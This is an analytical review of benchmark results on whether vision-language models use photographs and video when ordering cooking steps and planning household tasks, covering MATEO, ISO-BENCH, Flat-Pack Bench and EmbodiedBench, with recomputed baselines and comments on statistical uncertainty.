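| GPT-5.1 (20% of test set) | 0.62 | 0.71 | **0.74** | +0.12 |
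| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.57 | 0.58 | **0.68** | +0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.15 | 0.09 | **0.21** | +0.06 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | **0.59** | 0.53 | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.46 | **0.58** | 0.34 | −0.12 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | **0.22** | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

Three models did best with both inputs, two with text alone and one with photographs alone. Roccabruna and colleagues write that most of the models struggle to use both inputs effectively. By this count half do, though Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored so low that its gain from having both hardly counts as success. They also conclude that having both inputs is critical for the task, which is too strong. GPT-5.1 lost only 3 points when it had the photographs but no text, and on roughly 500 pairs that difference could be luck. The 12 points it gained from having both inputs rather than text alone are harder to dismiss.

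The gain from photographs depends heavily on the prompt. With worked examples, photographs raised GPT-5.1's score by 43 points, from 0.27 to 0.70. With chain of thought, they raised it by 11, from 0.62 to 0.73. The gains differ almost entirely because the text-only score was more than twice as high with the chain-of-thought prompt, which asked the model to name one relation instead of answering three questions. Much of the 43-point gain may therefore reflect unusable answers in the text-only condition. For InternVL3.5-38B, photographs lowered the score by 10 points under one prompt and raised it by 13 under another.

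### A model that always answers "independent"

Suppose a model ignored both steps and always answered "independent". The test set has 1,573 independent pairs and 993 dependent ones. (The paper gives 933 for the dependent pairs in swapped order, apparently a misprint, since swapping doesn't change their number.) The model would be right on every independent pair in both orders and wrong on every dependent one. If accuracy is the share of pairs answered correctly, its score would be

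1,573 ÷ (1,573 + 993) ≈ 0.61

This is a calculation from the published counts, and Roccabruna and colleagues do not report it. It assumes a denominator for the accuracy figures, because neither the paper nor its appendix defines one. Their code repository, which had two commits and a one-line readme in February 2026, doesn't clarify it either. If they scored the two kinds of pair separately and averaged the results, always answering "independent" would score 0.50. Swapping the steps doesn't guard against this constant answer, because "independent" is the only answer that stays the same when the order is reversed.

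A program that read nothing could score 0.61. The five open models have 75 scores between them (five prompts and three input conditions each), and only one of these, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 0.68, is clearly higher than that baseline. The same model scored 0.57 from text, which is below the baseline, so it was not performing well without the photographs.

Scores just below 0.61 are also hard to compare with one another. InternVL3.5-8B may have scored 0.58 from photographs by recognising what happens in them, or by answering "independent" whenever it could not determine how two photographs were related. Separate scores for each relation would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives them only for the image-plus-text condition.

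Those scores show that some models do far more than repeat one answer. The next table gives F1 for each relation. The last row is again calculated, for a model that always gives the same answer.

| Model and prompt | "Before" | "After" | "Independent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, worked examples | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, worked examples | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, chain of thought | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
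| InternVL3.5-8B, chain of thought | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Always "independent" | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B identifies many dependencies that the constant answer misses. With chain of thought, its accuracy is still only 0.59, because it loses credit for every pair on which it contradicts itself after the swap. A score near 0.6 can therefore come from a model that recognizes many dependencies between cooking steps but answers inconsistently, or from one that gives the same answer for every pair.

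The share of independent pairs is high partly because the researchers included a dependent pair only if an arrow joins the two steps directly. Sixty recipes of this length contain roughly 7,300 pairs of steps. If the 1,573 include all the independent ones, the test leaves out about 4,700 pairs that depend on each other through an intermediate step. Including them would lower the score of the constant answer to about 0.22 and would probably make the test harder for real models too. Of the 50 GPT-4o mistakes that Lal and colleagues examined, 40% involved a dependency that ran through another step.

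### Worked examples without pictures

The worked examples in the prompts contain only text, even when the model has to judge photographs. One shows that someone must grate lemon zest before adding it to a strawberry sauce, and another that celery and carrots can go into the pan in either order. The chain-of-thought and self-reflection prompts use the same examples. The examples therefore match the test format for a text-only model, while a model given photographs has to apply them to a different kind of input. Roccabruna and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to try examples with pictures.

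This may explain many of the cases in which photographs seemed to do harm. Testing six models with five prompts gives 30 comparisons between text-only and image-plus-text scores. Photographs raised the score in 19 comparisons and lowered it in nine, but only seven of the losses were larger than one point. All seven occurred with prompts that included the text-only examples. When the prompt had instructions but no examples, adding photographs changed the six models' scores by +31, +8, +3, +3, +1 and −1 points.

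For instance, adding the examples to the instructions raised InternVL3.5-8B's text-only score from 0.31 to 0.46, lowered its image-only score from 0.58 to 0.39, and barely changed its score with both. But the examples can't fully explain the pattern. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-5.1 improved with both inputs when given the same examples, so some models do apply them to photographs. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored almost zero without examples, so photographs could hardly have lowered its score in that condition.

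Some low scores reflect the form of the answer more than its content. Under the self-reflection prompt, LLaVA-OneVision-7B failed to reflect or to give a final answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 2.71% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.03% for GPT-5.1. InternVL3.5-8B kept to the required format only after the researchers removed a marker that opens the model's turn. GPT-5.1 tended to skip the requested reasoning until they added a sentence requiring it. These changes were reasonable, but they mean the models didn't all receive quite the same prompt.

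The baseline prompt had a different problem. No model scored above 0.29 with it in any input condition, and most scored 0.10 or less. Without instructions, the models favoured "before" and "after", and InternVL3.5-8B's F1 on independent pairs was zero. The wording probably contributed. To recognise independent steps, the model has to agree that they can be done "in parallel", but it could reasonably answer no if one cook can't do both at once, even when their order doesn't matter. The instructions explain that "parallel" here means the order is arbitrary. With them, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score from both inputs rose from 0.17 to 0.61. The baseline seems to measure how a model interprets the question more than what it knows about recipes, so its small visual gains are weak evidence of how models use images.

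### What the descriptions leave out

The positive gains need scrutiny as well, because several features of MATEO put the text at a disadvantage.

Some of the gain from adding images might disappear if the models could read the whole recipe. Roccabruna and colleagues tested them only on isolated step descriptions. One of the worked examples, "Pour it into the cup", doesn't specify what to pour. A photograph of raspberry juice would supply that detail, but so would the previous line of the recipe, which a system planning from a recipe would normally have.

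The annotation rules also favour photographs. A description can mention several actions, including actions from other steps, while the photograph shows one. The researchers told annotators to judge the order by the part of the text that matches the photograph, or by the photograph itself if the text didn't mention the pictured action. A model with only the text may therefore not be able to tell which action counts. For a description such as "melt the butter, then stir in the flour", the photograph can raise the score just by showing that the question is about the flour.

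Translation also puts the text at a disadvantage. Some models did worse in Italian in early trials, so Roccabruna and colleagues had Llama-3-8B, a small language model, translate every step into English. They checked a sample by hand and found the quality high. Any remaining mistakes affect only the descriptions, not the photographs. Even a correct translation can lose information, because the gender of an Italian pronoun may show which ingredient it refers to, while English has only "it".

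These three features probably inflate the visual gain, while the text-only examples probably reduce it. The published results don't show which effect is larger. The 11-point gain for Qwen2.5-VL-72B is good evidence that photographs improved its answers in this setup, but not that it would need them if given a complete recipe.

### After fine-tuning

Roccabruna and colleagues also fine-tuned InternVL3.5-8B on the task, using steps from 210 other recipes. They trained a separate version for each input condition with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They trained each version on about 12,000 examples, using each example once.

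| InternVL3.5-8B, prompt with instructions | Text-only | Image-only | Image-plus-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Before fine-tuning, adding text to the photographs lowered this model's score by 24 points, which looked like a clear failure to combine the inputs. After fine-tuning, it had the best image-plus-text score of any open model in the study. Roccabruna and colleagues suggest that small models may be unable to attend to both inputs effectively. But fine-tuning raised the score from 0.34 to 0.69 without making the language model any larger, which is evidence against size being the main reason. The prompting results don't fit the idea well either. The 38-billion-parameter InternVL model did worse with both inputs than with text alone, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better.

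The fine-tuned scores are the opposite of what text dominance would predict. The model did almost as well with photographs alone as with photographs and text, and with text alone it did no better than the constant answer. Roccabruna and colleagues report consistent predictions on 76% of the dependent pairs for one fine-tuned version, so at least that version had learned more than the constant answer. The visual gain is 8 points, but adding text to the photographs gains only one point, too little to distinguish from zero. In this form of the task, most of the information the model could learn to use was in the pictures.

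Pan and colleagues found the reverse, with text 13 points ahead of images. Their network read all the steps of a recipe together, so neighbouring steps could clarify a vague description. It also used an older image encoder, which they suspected missed details such as an ingredient's colour or state. In MATEO, each description stands alone and the correct answers are based on the photographs. Any of these differences could explain the reversal.

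A good image-only score also doesn't prove that the model understands preconditions. Directly dependent steps often take place in the same bowl or pan, and GialloZafferano's uniform overhead photographs make the match easy to spot. Pan and colleagues found that image similarity was a useful clue to dependence, though a weak one by itself. A fine-tuned model could learn to call steps dependent when the containers match, then order them by how close to finished the food looks. It would be using the images, but it would fail if the cook washed and reused one bowl. Substituting photographs of the same actions in different containers would test whether the model does this, but Roccabruna and colleagues didn't try it.

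### Trouble with "after"

The models were worse at recognising "after" than "before", even though both sets of questions use the same pairs of steps. With chain of thought, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.42 when the steps appeared in reverse order, and InternVL3.5-8B's fell from 0.71 to 0.18. Roccabruna and colleagues attribute this to a bias from training. Most written procedures list earlier steps first, so a model may assume that whichever step it reads first is done first.

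Lal and colleagues suspected a similar tendency in text models and tested for it by swapping independent steps in the recipe. The swap didn't change the correct answer, but when GPT-4o answered without an explanation, it gave the same answer before and after the swap only 48% of the time.

Photographs could correct this bias, because a picture of sliced cake shows that the baking is over wherever the picture appears in the prompt. MATEO's published scores can't confirm this, since the results for "after" cover only the condition with both text and photographs, but they do show that photographs don't remove the bias. The prompt matters more, as Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0.71 on "after" when given worked examples with the same photographs.

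GPT-5.1's results may also understate what current models can do from text, because Roccabruna and colleagues switched off its internal reasoning so that it would follow their own reasoning steps. Without any pictures, the reasoning model o1-preview did much better than the others on Lal and colleagues' questions. If newer models gain as much on MATEO, their text-only scores could rise and the gain from adding pictures could shrink. There appear to be no published MATEO scores for later models as of December 2026. The nearest later work, *Order Matters* (Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues, 2026), tested a different task. Its models had to tell correctly ordered picture sequences from shuffled ones, and they performed close to chance.

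## What happens when part of the plan is shown only in a picture?

In MATEO, a model sees both steps in the same form, so it can sometimes judge their order from the descriptions alone. ISO-BENCH, which Sadana and colleagues released in July 2025, gives several steps as text and one only as a picture. Reading the text shouldn't be enough here, because the model has to recognise the pictured step before it can work out how that step relates to the others.

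### One frame and a few written steps

Sadana and colleagues built 764 examples from 480 instructional videos, most of them about cooking. For each example, they paired one frame from the middle of a step with two to four written steps from the start or end of the same plan. In the prompt, they state the goal and ask whether the pictured step must come before the first written step or, in other examples, after the last one. The correct answer is yes in half of the examples.

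The score is the average of two F1 values, one for "yes" and one for "no". Flipping a coin would give about 0.50, while always giving the same answer would give about 0.33. The table shows seven of the ten models. Sadana and colleagues tested o3 and o4-mini only with an explanation first. (Their text credits o4-mini with the best score, but their results table gives it to o3.)

| Model | Answer only | Explanation first |
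|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | **0.62** |
| o4-mini | – | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | **0.57** | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| One human, 200 examples | 0.98 | – |

Some of the low scores come from models that gave nearly the same answer every time. Without an explanation, Llama-3.2 was right on 99% of the "no" examples and 1% of the "yes" examples. LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to about 95% of both kinds. Neither the picture nor the text can have had much effect on those answers.

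Qwen2.5-VL's drop from 0.55 to 0.39 probably comes from a limit on reply length. Sadana and colleagues attribute such drops to weak chain-of-thought abilities in open models, but they also limited each reply to 120 tokens, including the explanation. Qwen's published precision and recall can both be correct only if roughly 40% of its replies contained no usable answer, and many of its explanations may have hit the token limit.

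It is also not entirely clear what the "no" examples test. In the main text, Sadana and colleagues describe them as showing a step that doesn't depend on the written ones, such as putting cutlets in the oven while someone else prepares a garnish. In an appendix, they say the frames for these examples came from inside the written snippet. If the appendix is right, the text does state the pictured step in half of the examples, and a model could answer by matching the picture to the list without inferring preconditions.

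### Failing to use a picture and failing to reason from it

Models could score this close to chance even if they used the pictures. A model might correctly recognise someone coating chicken cutlets in a frame but fail to infer that the coating has to come before the frying, and so answer wrongly.

To find out what went wrong, Sadana and colleagues examined 100 explanations in which GPT-4o or o3 reached the wrong answer:

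- In 62%, the model failed to see that the pictured step was a precondition or an effect of a written step.
- In 16%, it mistook the pictured step for another one.
- In 14%, it took an action in progress to be finished.
- In 8%, it misidentified the objects in the picture.

The last three groups, all failures to read the picture, make up 38% of the sample. Most of the mistakes were therefore mistakes of reasoning, if the explanations are a fair guide to how the models reached their answers. That is far from certain, because a model can write a plausible explanation for an answer it reached in some other way. It is also puzzling that the largest group is described as dependencies the model missed, because the published recall figures imply that GPT-4o more often reported a dependency where there was none (about 183 times, against 126 missed dependencies).

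Results on written recipes also suggest that the difficulty is in reasoning. The language models Lal and colleagues tested did about as badly on similar questions when answering directly, even with no pictures to misread. The recipes and questions differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

In *Chain-of-Procedure*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate models' ability to recognize what a picture shows from their ability to reason beyond it. They showed models a picture from partway through a procedure and asked either which written step it showed or which step came next. Models did worse at predicting the next step, but the size of the gap is unclear because the paper reports it as 3% in one paragraph and 23.9% in the next.

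ISO-BENCH has no condition that removes or replaces the picture. Three additions would help to show where the models fail:

| If the model… | No picture | A picture that reverses the correct answer | A caption of the pictured step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignores the picture | Score stays the same | Answers stay the same | Score rises if the model can reason from text |
| misreads the picture | Score changes little | Some answers change | Score rises |
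| reads the picture but reasons badly | Score changes little | Some answers change | Score stays low |

Removing the picture would reveal little here, because GPT-4o's score of 0.57 is only 0.07 above chance and can't fall far whatever the cause. Swapping the picture would be more informative. A researcher could keep the written frying steps, replace the frame of someone coating cutlets with one of someone chopping parsley, and count how many answers change beyond the number that change between repeated runs. The caption condition would be easy to run because YouCook2, the main source of videos, already includes a written description of each step.

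The scores show that the best models had some relevant information. o3 answered about 61% of the 764 balanced questions correctly, which is around six standard errors above chance. The missing conditions would show how much of that information came from the pictures.

### Putting shuffled steps in order

An older task does include text-only and image-only conditions. In *Understanding Multimodal Procedural Knowledge by Sequencing Multimodal Instructional Manuals*, Wu, Spangher and colleagues (2021) shuffled the steps of illustrated WikiHow articles and recipes from the RecipeQA collection, then asked people and models to restore the original order of up to five steps. Every step had both a description and a picture, and the researchers chose these sources because the text and pictures often complement each other.

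The table gives the percentage of sequences that the best model for each condition put in exactly the right order. Random guessing would order five steps correctly less than 1% of the time.

| | Text-only | Image-only | Image-plus-text | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, WikiHow | 58.7 | 5.0 | 65.7 | +7.0 |
| Humans, WikiHow | 66.9 | 47.5 | 79.6 | +12.7 |
| Best model, RecipeQA | 57.0 | 16.0 | 68.0 | +11.0 |
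| Humans, RecipeQA | 78.6 | 64.5 | 83.1 | +4.6 |

Pictures helped people on both WikiHow and RecipeQA, so they contained information about the order that the text left unclear. On WikiHow, people gained almost twice as much from the pictures as the models did. On RecipeQA, the models gained more than people did, perhaps because people could already order most of the recipes from the text. The models did very poorly with pictures alone, but pictures could still resolve some ambiguities in the text.

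These models predate today's general vision-language models. They were smaller networks that Wu and colleagues trained specifically to output an order. The text-only network had a different design from the one that took both text and pictures, so the visual gain includes any benefit from the change of design. The gain also depended on training. Wu and colleagues trained some networks further to detect when pictures in a sequence had changed places and to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Without this extra training, the best gain on WikiHow was only 2.3 points.

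Some steps can come in more than one order. If the pictures merely reveal the order the author chose, the text-only condition could be at an unfair disadvantage. Wu and colleagues checked this by asking annotators for other valid orders and accepting those too. The models' visual gain on WikiHow barely changed, at 6.3 points, and the human gain was 12.2 points. Most of the benefit from pictures therefore did not come from revealing the author's preferred order.

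In *Can you SPLICE it together?*, Ballout, Wilfred and colleagues (2025) gave general vision-language models a similar task. They cut 3,381 instructional videos into two to seven clips each and shuffled the clips. The models saw the clips, short written descriptions of them, or both. The table again gives the percentage of videos whose clips were put in exactly the right order. Random ordering would score 21%.

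| | Text-only | Video-only | Video-plus-text | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.7 | 51.1 | **69.4** | +16.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46.4 | 46.0 | 59.4 | +12.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 33.2 | 30.9 | 43.5 | +10.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 54.0 | 29.9 | 57.1 | +3.1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 47.7 | 29.0 | 48.6 | +0.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 42.1 | 22.6 | 42.6 | +0.5 |
| Humans | – | 84.9 | 83.3 | – |

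Adding descriptions to the clips raised every model's score but not the human score. Ballout and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on language priors than on visual understanding. LLaVA-OneVision's results fit that conclusion, since it scored barely above chance with the clips alone and gained almost nothing when they were added to the text. But the Gemini models scored about equally well with either input alone and much better with both, which doesn't fit.

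A model can gain less from clips without being worse at interpreting them. The two Qwen models share a vision encoder and do about equally well from clips alone, but the larger one does 21 points better from text. Adding clips helps the larger model less, probably because the text already lets it solve many of the sequences that the clips would have helped with.

The human scores probably overstate people's ability somewhat, because the annotators were among the paper's authors and the researchers removed videos that both annotators in a pair found impossible to order. Still, people did far better than the models from clips alone, so the clips contained useful information about the order.

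### Blank, unrelated and reordered videos

Cooking steps usually follow a familiar order, so a model that knows this order can often sort a list of steps without watching the video. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, tested for this with videos from YouCook2, the main source for ISO-BENCH. They asked models which action came first, which came last, or what the whole order was. They kept the prompt the same but changed the video, which either showed the steps in an unusual order, was entirely black, or was unrelated to the question. With a black or unrelated video, the correct response was to report that the video was blank or the action absent.

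| Percentage correct | Reordered video | Black video | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 9.3 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.5 | 56.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.0 | 14.9 | 19.2 |
| Humans | 94.9 | 100.0 | 96.1 |

A no-image test can mislead about whether a model uses video. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always gave an answer when the video was black, but when a real video showed the steps in an unusual order, it followed the video more than two thirds of the time. GPT-5-nano often recognised that a video was blank but rarely followed the order in a real one.

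Depending on the model, 56% to 70% of mistakes matched the usual order of the recipe, compared with 2.6% of human mistakes. Sethuraman and colleagues pooled all three conditions for this figure, so it doesn't show how often a model follows the usual order when a video plainly contradicts it.

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens When*, measured this more directly. They gave models instructional videos with three to six events, with a caption for each, and asked for the order in which the events appeared. On one set of videos, GPT-4o got the whole order right 40.8% of the time. When the researchers rearranged the events within the videos, its accuracy fell to 2.1%. For 80% of the videos that it got right before the change and wrong afterwards, it gave the same order both times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did much the same.

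GPT-4o could nevertheless read the order of events from a video. Ahn and colleagues also joined unrelated clips, such as someone swimming followed by someone eating spaghetti, so that there was no usual order. With four such clips, GPT-4o listed the events in the right order 80% of the time, compared with 85% for humans. These clips showed actions that models recognise easily, so the comparison with the instructional videos isn't perfect. But it suggests that GPT-4o could often see the right order in the instructional videos and gave the familiar one anyway.

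ISO-BENCH can't detect this behaviour, because its plans keep their normal order. A model that recognised the pictured step and then relied only on what usually happens in recipes would often be right.

### Furniture parts with numbers instead of names

*Flat-Pack Bench* (2026) makes it harder for models to guess answers from the text, because its questions refer to furniture parts only by number. It has 602 multiple-choice questions about 50 videos of people assembling IKEA furniture, and a separate labelled frame shows which part each number refers to. A name such as "top railing" could let a model answer from general knowledge about furniture, but "part 7" gives no clue about where the part goes or when someone attaches it.

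The best model, InternVL3-78B, answered 41.0% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 scored 37.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32.9%, while random guessing would score about 26%. Three computer science students answered each question, and their majority vote was correct 94.2% of the time. Paid online participants scored 72.6% on a subset where the students scored 98.9%, according to the supplement to *Flat-Pack Bench*, so even people need to take some care with the task.

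About a quarter of the questions concern the order in which someone attaches the parts. The researchers asked these again without the video, leaving only the labelled frame, the question and the answer options. They then shuffled the part numbers to check whether the numbers provided clues to the answers.

| Ordering questions, % correct | With video | Without video | Without video, numbers shuffled |
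|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.7 | 40.7 | 35.7 |
| InternVL3-78B | 43.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Humans | 93.5 | 30.3 | – |

People did little better than chance without the video, so the questions do require it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored exactly the same with or without it. The researchers suspected that the model was exploiting a pattern in the part numbers, and its score fell by 5 points when they shuffled the numbers. This is weak evidence, because the three shuffled runs had a standard deviation of 3.6 points and InternVL3's score rose slightly after the same change. Even with shuffled numbers, both models stayed about 10 points above chance. The labelled frame may help them, for instance by showing a hand holding the next part.

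The researchers conclude that models don't use the videos effectively, but the results differ by model and by question. Without the video, InternVL3's score fell by almost 12 points on questions about the order in which parts came together. Qwen's score on those questions didn't fall, but it dropped from 45.5% to 21.0% on questions that required matching parts between two labelled frames from different moments. Qwen evidently used the video to follow individual parts.

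Mistakes on this benchmark also look different from those on ISO-BENCH. The researchers collected 200 wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, had people comment on its reasoning summaries, and used the same model to sort the comments into categories. Failing to identify a part across the image and the video made up 37% of the errors, losing track of a part as it moved made up 32%, and getting the sequence of events wrong made up only 18%. When table legs look alike and people keep turning them over, a model can fail before it has to reason about order. A frame of someone frying cutlets is much easier to recognise, so a mistake there is more likely to come from the reasoning.

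### Newer models

Models from 2026 do much better on at least one similar task. *Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested 28 models on 699 questions about scenes, image sequences and plans. On the 40 questions about the order of events in an image sequence, Qwen3.8-Max scored 92.5% and Kimi-K3 90.0%. Across the whole benchmark, Qwen3.8-Max scored 75.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 65.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 51.4%.

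Much of the improvement may come from better reasoning. Feng and colleagues tested ten models on the same images with thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised scores by an average of 19 points on questions about image sequences and 31 points on multi-step planning. Writing out an explanation helped much less on ISO-BENCH, where it raised the stronger models' F1 by a few hundredths of a point at most, and it slightly lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score on Flat-Pack Bench.

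The models still have trouble following the same object through a sequence. When they had to count objects without counting any twice, Qwen3.8-Max scored 38% and Kimi-K3 48%. They can often put events in order, but furniture assembly also requires this kind of tracking.

Feng and colleagues didn't test the models without the images or with the events rearranged into an unlikely order. A model that recognises each event in a cooking sequence could sort them by what normally happens in a kitchen, so a score of 92.5% doesn't show that the model would notice a cook doing something unusual.

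## Can a household agent plan without seeing the room?

A household agent is a program that does chores in a home, usually a simulated one. Unlike a model that only puts recipe steps in order, it also acts on its plan, so researchers can check the result, such as whether the lettuce ended up in the refrigerator. Some agents have done about as well without seeing the room, although their chores seem to require it.

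### Plans from the instruction alone

Before today's vision-language models existed, Thomason and colleagues, in *Shifting the Baseline* (2018), tested agents on Room-to-Room, where they follow written directions through a building. Jansen (2020), in *Visually-Grounded Planning without Vision*, reports that models given only the directions or only the images often did nearly as well as models given both, and sometimes better. Jansen also cites Hu and colleagues (2019), who found that two leading agents did significantly worse with both inputs than with one. Combining separate models for each input could improve the results, which suggests that both inputs were useful but the agents failed to combine them.

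Jansen then tried household planning without images. ALFRED is a benchmark of chores in simulated homes, with requests such as "put a hot piece of bread on a plate". Jansen trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to turn each request into a list of commands, and tested it on 7,571 requests from outside its training set. A plan counted as correct only if every command matched the one in the same position in the reference plan. GPT-2 got 26% of the plans right, or 22% if "lamp" didn't count as a match for "desk lamp". The best agents of the time completed less than 5% of ALFRED tasks, but they also had to carry out their plans, which GPT-2 didn't have to do.

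The reference plans typically start by sending the agent to the first object's location, which the request may not mention. Supplying this one location more than doubled the share of correct plans, to 58% (53% with strict matching). Locations were also the main remaining problem. In a sample of 100 wrong plans, 45 had a wrong location and only 4 a wrong object, because the requests often make clear which objects to use.

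GPT-2 had partly learned patterns specific to this dataset. Its plans often put used cutlery in the microwave or the refrigerator, as many of the training plans do. However, the scoring also rejected some workable plans, such as those that did two independent errands in the opposite order.

### GPT-4o with and without images

Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *EmbodiedBench*, but with vision-language models that carry out their plans. Their 1,128 tasks cover four simulated environments. In EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat, the agent does chores with high-level actions such as "find an apple". In EB-Navigation, it walks up to an object using short steps and 90-degree turns. In EB-Manipulation, it controls a robot arm by giving seven numbers for the hand's position, angle and grip.

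At each planning step, the model normally receives the current camera picture. It describes the picture, reasons about what to do and lists its next actions. If an action fails, the model plans again. Yang and colleagues tested 19 models this way and repeated the test without images for two of them, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| | GPT-4o, image-plus-text | GPT-4o, text-only | Visual gain | GPT-4o-mini, image-plus-text | GPT-4o-mini, text-only | Visual gain |
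|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED (300 tasks) | 56.3 | 58.0 | −1.7 | 24.0 | 31.3 | −7.3 |
| EB-Habitat (300 tasks) | 59.0 | 56.0 | +3.0 | 32.7 | 36.7 | −4.0 |
| EB-Navigation (300 tasks) | 57.7 | 17.4 | +40.3 | 32.8 | 8.3 | +24.5 |
| EB-Manipulation (228 tasks) | 28.9 | 16.2 | +12.7 | 4.8 | 6.6 | −1.8 |

GPT-4o did the household chores about equally well with and without images. The differences of 1.7 and 3 points are smaller than the standard error of about 4 points for the difference between two scores on 300 tasks. GPT-4o-mini did better without images, completing 204 of 600 tasks across both environments from text alone and 170 with images. This difference is about two standard errors, so the images may have hurt its performance.

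Yang and colleagues write that removing vision lowers performance on low-level tasks by 40% to 70%. This is true of GPT-4o, but GPT-4o-mini did slightly better at manipulation without images. It completed so few manipulation tasks either way (11 with images and 15 without) that the difference is almost no evidence that images hurt its performance.

### What the averages hide

Yang and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into subsets that test different abilities. The visual-appearance tasks describe objects by their colour or shape, and the spatial tasks describe them by their position. The long tasks require many actions, typically more than 15 in EB-ALFRED. Each household subset has 50 tasks.

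| GPT-4o, % of tasks completed | EB-ALFRED, image-plus-text | EB-ALFRED, text-only | EB-Habitat, image-plus-text | EB-Habitat, text-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64 | 62 | 86 | 82 |
| Common sense | 54 | 64 | 44 | 52 |
| Complex instructions | 68 | 70 | 56 | 58 |
| Visual appearance | 46 | 52 | 68 | 74 |
| Spatial | 52 | 46 | 36 | 34 |
| Long | 54 | 54 | 64 | 36 |

GPT-4o did better without images on the tasks that describe what objects look like, which is the opposite of what one would expect. But the differences are small for subsets of this size. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the standard error of its score on *n* tasks is

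√(p(1 − p) / n)

or about 7 points for 50 tasks and a success rate near 50%. For the difference between two such scores, the standard error is about 10 points. A 6-point difference is three tasks in each environment, and even with both environments combined (63 tasks out of 100 against 57) it is less than one standard error. The results give no sign that images helped on these tasks, but they don't show that images hurt.

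The drop from 64% to 36% on long EB-Habitat tasks is harder to attribute to chance. It is 2.8 standard errors, and a difference that large would occur by chance in about one in 200 comparisons. But it is also the largest of the 12 differences in the table, and the probability that at least one of 12 would be this large by chance is about 6%. The published tables give only totals, so a more precise task-by-task test isn't possible.

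The result for visual appearance doesn't extend to low-level actions. On navigation tasks that describe objects by their appearance, GPT-4o's score fell from 60.0% to 16.7% without images. On manipulation tasks of this kind, it scored 19.4% (7 of 36) both with and without images.

A blind agent may be able to identify objects from descriptions of their appearance. One EB-Habitat request asks the agent to take a small red object with a green top to a large grey piece of furniture with a backrest. The permitted actions include picking up a strawberry and placing things on a sofa. A language model could probably guess both from the words alone, because its training data contains many descriptions of such objects.

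### What a blind agent can still read

Yang and colleagues conclude that high-level tasks depend more on text than on images. Their prompts contain a lot of text, some of which describes the room.

In EB-ALFRED, the list of permitted actions changes with the scene and has between 171 and 298 entries. If it includes "find a DeskLamp", a blind agent has good reason to think the scene contains a desk lamp. The "find" action also takes the agent to any object in the scene, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. The EB-Habitat list reveals less because it always has the same 70 actions, which include picking up any of 33 objects, whether or not they are present. The agent can only travel to furniture and similar places, and may have to visit several before it finds what it needs.

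This difference could explain why GPT-4o lost 28 points on long tasks in EB-Habitat and none in EB-ALFRED. A sighted agent that arrives at a counter can see whether the wrench is there, while a blind one has to try to pick it up and read the result. The simulator ends the attempt after more than ten invalid actions, which may allow enough guesses to find one object but not three. This is an inference from the rules, since Yang and colleagues didn't analyse the blind agents' failures.

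Text feedback makes such guessing possible. When an action fails, the simulator may return the reason, for example that the agent can't pick something up because it is already holding another object. An agent with vision could often get the same information from the next image.

The prompts also include worked examples, ten for most of the household tasks and seven for the long EB-ALFRED ones. These show the agent household routines, such as picking up an object before turning on a lamp to examine it. They may also reveal facts that the agent should need the image to learn. One EB-Habitat example identifies table 1 as the black table. If the furniture keeps its colours across tasks, a blind agent can use this whenever a request refers to the black table.

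To measure how much this text matters, Yang and colleagues removed parts of it on the 50 basic EB-ALFRED tasks. Removing feedback lowered GPT-4o's success rate by 10 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 8. These drops are uncertain because they represent only five and four tasks. Removing the worked examples had a much clearer effect, lowering success from 64% for GPT-4o and 72% for Claude to around 40% for both.

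These ablations show that the text matters, but not that it replaces the images. If feedback makes up for missing images, removing it should hurt an agent without images more than one with them. Testing this requires running the agent with both images and feedback, with each alone, and with neither, and Yang and colleagues don't report the condition with neither.

Other household benchmarks also put scene information into the text. *RoboAgent* (2026) adapts its planning system to two text environments. In the first, the opening observation lists every piece of furniture or container in the room that can hold things. The second lists all the object categories at the start and then reports whether each action succeeded. The paper finds planning easier in the text version of the first environment than in the visual version.

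A text-only condition can give an agent better information than a picture would. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), agents searched for an object without images but received its exact distance and direction as numbers. Qwen3.5-27B found the object in 45.5% of attempts in familiar environments, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B in 6.8%. A driving model may similarly receive the car's measurements in its prompt.

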